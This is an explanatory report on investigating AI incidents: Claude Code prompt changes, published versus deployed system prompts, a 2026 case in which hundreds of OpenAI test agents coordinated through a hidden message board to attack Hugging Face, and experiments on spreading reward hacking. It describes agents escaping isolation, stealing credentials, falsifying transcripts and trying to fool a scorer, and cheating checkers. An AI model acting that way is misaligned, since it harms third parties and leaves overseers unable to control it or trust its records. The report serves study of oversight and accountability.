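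Someone reading only a log of the conversation might have missed this, because the cause was a setting sent with the request. If Claude Code still sent the old reasoning and left the API to discard it, even a complete log of the messages would have contained text that the model never received. The extra processing was another clue, since the shortened history no longer matched the cached one and the provider had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits faster than expected.

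Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its own models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

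Users had records of their own. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. Such files can show that an agent's behaviour changed, and roughly when, which helps an investigator decide which of the company's changes to examine.

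Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt with limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change for several weeks and found no regressions. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits.

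An effect of this size is hard to detect. Suppose that 3% means three percentage points, and that the agent completes 70% of tasks without the line and 67% with it. For the 95% interval to be no wider than the drop on either side, the number of runs *n* of each kind has to satisfy

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / n + 0.67 × 0.33 / n) ≤ 0.03

which gives *n* ≥ 1,841, or about 3,700 runs in total. Using the same tasks for both versions could reduce this number, but no individual user would notice such a difference in ordinary work. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or a margin of error. It also said that the line did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might have a different effect in another prompt.

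Unlike xAI's change in May, this change went through the company's normal process, so both a record of its approval and a signature on the prompt would have been valid. Anthropic's remedies therefore focus on testing. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue to test individual lines. It will release riskier changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

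Outsiders could have found the new line without Anthropic's help, because Claude Code sends its system prompt from the user's computer. Willison had intercepted an earlier version in October 2025. Anyone who captured the prompt before and after 16 April could have compared the two, though measuring the line's effect would have taken many reruns.

### Published prompts and prompts in use

After the May incident, xAI offered publication as a way to rebuild trust. Anthropic has published prompts since August 2024, for a narrower set of products. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compares what the two companies publish:

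| | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Prompts for Grok on its website and on X, including the bot that answers posts, and text added to API requests | Prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps |
| Where a reader can see changes | In the GitHub repository | In a log of updates for each model |
| Missing | Whatever fills the templates at run time, and text from other code | Tool descriptions, and prompts for other products |

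In November 2025, the institute found no such publication for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI does publish Codex's base instructions with its source code.

Published system prompts let outsiders test how an operator's instructions affect a model's answers. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published for different dates. With the prompt of 11 July 2025, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. This is good evidence that the published wording can change the model's answers, but weaker evidence of what users on X received, because a live request may have contained other text.

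Claude Opus 5's published system prompt includes a notice about the US export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend two other models in June 2026. In the notice, Anthropic asks Claude to confirm the facts if a user brings them up, and links to its own statement. Someone who asks Claude about the suspension can therefore read the prompt and see that Anthropic supplied the account.

xAI's repository also recorded a repair after the July incident. Grok 4, the model xAI had just released, searched the web when users asked for its surname and found a meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The output of one incident had become the input for another. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and the change was visible on GitHub.

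The old instructions of 7 July are the clearest evidence that published and live prompts can differ. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of the published prompts. He recommends that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, which would catch changes that somebody forgot to publish. But in July, other code added the instructions and xAI had not expected them, so even an up-to-date copy of the intended prompt would not have included them. To disclose them, xAI would have had to publish the instructions from the finished requests, after removing users' posts.

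xAI lists its published prompts as written in Jinja, a language for templates, so a reader gets the fixed wording but not the values that fill the gaps. Anthropic's gap is in the tools. In April 2026, Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Claude for an exact copy of its tool descriptions and got a list of 23 tools, including ones that search the user's earlier conversations. None of the descriptions were in Anthropic's published prompt.

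Asking a model for its system prompt is a convenient but unreliable way to check whether the published prompt is in use. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, refused to reveal its system prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then considered a display fault. When a prompt did appear, he noted that Grok might have found the regular Grok 4 prompt in a web search. A model that can search the web may therefore repeat the published prompt even when a different one is in use, so the two appear to match.

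A better question is one the model could answer only from hidden text. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right one, although his request had not included it. He then added the system prompt "speak french" and got the date in French. The test showed that OpenAI was supplying the date, but not the exact wording or what else OpenAI had added.

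The developer of a program that runs on the user's computer can publish the code that assembles the request as well as the prompts. In July 2026, xAI released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the prompts for the main agent and its sub-agents. Willison (2026) reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that the repository at first contained a single commit. Users could compare the prompts with the requests leaving their machines, but could not look up who had written a line or when xAI had added it.

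## The 2026 Hugging Face attack: instructions passed between agents

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No person had told them to. They got the idea, the login details and much of the method from messages that other agents had written.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

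### How the messages reached other agents

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret text called the flag. The prompt ruled out any other method. But some of the weaknesses can't be used to retrieve the flag, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that this makes 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible.

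Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Each worked in its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages, and the agents found they could leave short messages there as folder names. On 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages.

An agent that listed the folders received these messages as a tool result. OpenAI's ranking of roles gives tool results no authority by default, but many agents treated the messages as requests from colleagues. OpenAI had trained its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit carried over to channels nobody had provided.

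Agents also spread a false belief through the board that shaped most of their later work. The prompt warned that other methods would count as failure, and after reading a paper about ExploitGym, agents concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They passed this on to newcomers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they didn't dare rely on this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. They instead spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

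### Work that agents assigned to each other

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began to coordinate the others. It wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July.

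Agents that received assignments from the coordinator often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 (30%) had received work that descended from the coordinator's assignments. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 14% to 46%.

When a lead agent starts a sub-agent, the harness can record which call started which run. No such record existed in this attack because the agents were already running and found each other's messages on their own. The investigators had to match messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

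One chain of instructions began when agent 49903 proposed a script that would report on the scorer after an agent submitted its answer. Several agents tried this with limited success. The coordinator later read their reports and put other agents in charge of the work. These agents recruited volunteers that had little budget left, since the experiment could make an agent fail its own task. One volunteer, URI23816B, eventually sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An investigator who had only the recruiter's request would not know that the idea came from 49903.

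An agent may receive an assignment but act for other reasons. AI analysts classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. They counted an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for 25 agents, and wanting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason for 97. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

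Some messages put more direct pressure on the agent reading them. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay it. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, saying the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent then decided in its reasoning to go ahead, but it is unclear whether it did. The wording of the message is slightly uncertain because the investigators pieced it together from two fragments.

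Any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of the day, agents had published keys under 19 names and sent 429 signed messages, out of about 63,000 non-file messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not that the key holder had authority to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

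### Agents that refused

A few agents held back. One noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Another had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It chose to do neither, but continued to explore with stolen credentials.

A third agent planned to email the owner of a private dataset through a hacked machine, and asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent called 38148C vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent dropped the plan. This is one of the clearer cases of a message changing an action, because the third agent's reasoning contains both the plan and the decision to obey the veto. An agent with the same name as the vetoing agent had posted working Hugging Face credentials the day before the attack escalated.

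More often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials.

### Checking for missing records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the board and from transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. They estimated how many transcripts were missing by picking random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one.

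| Visit | Transcripts available | Messages traced to an author |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, later about 280 | Not yet tested |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | 3 of 15 messages about the attack; OpenAI later found 6 |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 messages of all kinds |

OpenAI had selected the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts would have been enough for a plausible account of the attack but left out most of the agents' activity. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the likely author of six more. They estimate that the final set contains a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

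Much of the rest was lost when sandboxes reset, since each reset erased recent parts of the agent's transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending, and the reasoning behind them was gone.

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a test on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The timing matters for judging whether one agent influenced another, because a message can't have caused an action that came before it.

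### Falsified transcripts

The agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Those they found were aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people.

Agents also edited log files inside their own sandboxes, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. An operator should therefore keep the main log on a system the agent cannot reach. An agent may still be able to reach a recorder on the same machine, because some agents gained control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox.

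A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified transcripts, because they were already false when OpenAI recorded them. A second record from another system, such as the server that received the agent's request, might have exposed them. The agents' reasoning can also help, because a search found no attempts to falsify it, and in some transcripts it openly described the falsification.

The board itself was less secure. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no successful attempt. However, agents had gained administrator access to the system behind the board by 19 July, so they could have altered messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

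OpenAI's own report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, or only to attempts to change existing entries, but its report doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack used. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only part of it.

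The analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators had no evidence that the analysts lied, but doubted that they would have noticed if the analysts had.

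A later test measured how well AI models investigate such a case on their own. It used a different message board, described in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026). Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki while doing a web search task, and human researchers had already published a report on the posts. The test gave twelve models the wiki's logs and up to two hours to investigate, then scored their reports mainly on how many of the researchers' findings they included.

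The best model averaged 51.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% with two hours and 29% with ten minutes. OpenAI's models were less likely than other models to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. They did no better when the testers replaced OpenAI's name with Anthropic's throughout the logs, so there was no clear sign that they were protecting OpenAI.

The test probably makes the job look easier than it was at OpenAI. It gave the models a fixed set of records, so they did not have to notice that most of the transcripts were missing or ask for the rest.

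### The dispute over access

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate. It could remove any non-public information from their report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the report paraphrases other passages. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

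Critics argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It left out the training runs since May in which agents had used such boards, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, and they depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. Some critics wanted outside investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

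Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also say they have noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to those conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more records when they found gaps. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood Research, says the access "sets an excellent precedent".

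The critics have the better case on causes, because the investigators could describe what the agents did in July, but their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators are more convincing on completeness, since they measured how much was missing and got OpenAI to supply most of it. However, both sets of records they compared came from OpenAI, so the comparison would not have revealed any activity the company had left out of both.

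### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI's report covers a longer period. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests the next day, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

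The agents rebuilt the channel without the old messages. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels, which probably made the idea more likely to occur to them. An investigator with the complete model input from July could therefore still miss one of the causes.

The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents and found that about 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, while about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. They add that the two motives were often hard to separate.

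OpenAI lists three causes: impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages that led other models away from their goal. The evidence for the first is good. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also replaced the short system prompt from the evaluation with the prompt and harness it uses in its products. The agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Because OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the instructions.

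The most direct test of the third cause would be to rerun agents with and without the board's messages. Neither report gives results from such a test. The outside investigators could not have run it with the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to that model after the incident.

### Experiments on how cheating spreads

Agents can also influence each other without giving instructions. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of Google DeepMind's agents found a way to get false mathematical proofs past an automated checker. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques and found the false proofs. The checker soon accepted "solutions" to all 34 of the group's remaining problems. This suggests that the examples spread the cheating, but some agents might have found the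 same weakness independently.

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) separates these possibilities with controlled experiments. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test. The agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or violate its instructions and cheat by writing code to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

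Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. The file was still empty in that round, so they had no teammates' code to copy.

The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, under which code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, with an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. An investigator who looked only for messages between agents would have missed the cause, because it was in the experimenter's prompt.

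In other experiments in the series, teammates' examples also had a large effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. These results show that an example in a shared file can change what an agent does even if nobody has told it to follow the example. However, Vaid's agents were solving small programming problems, so we can't infer from these figures how many of the 700 agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board.
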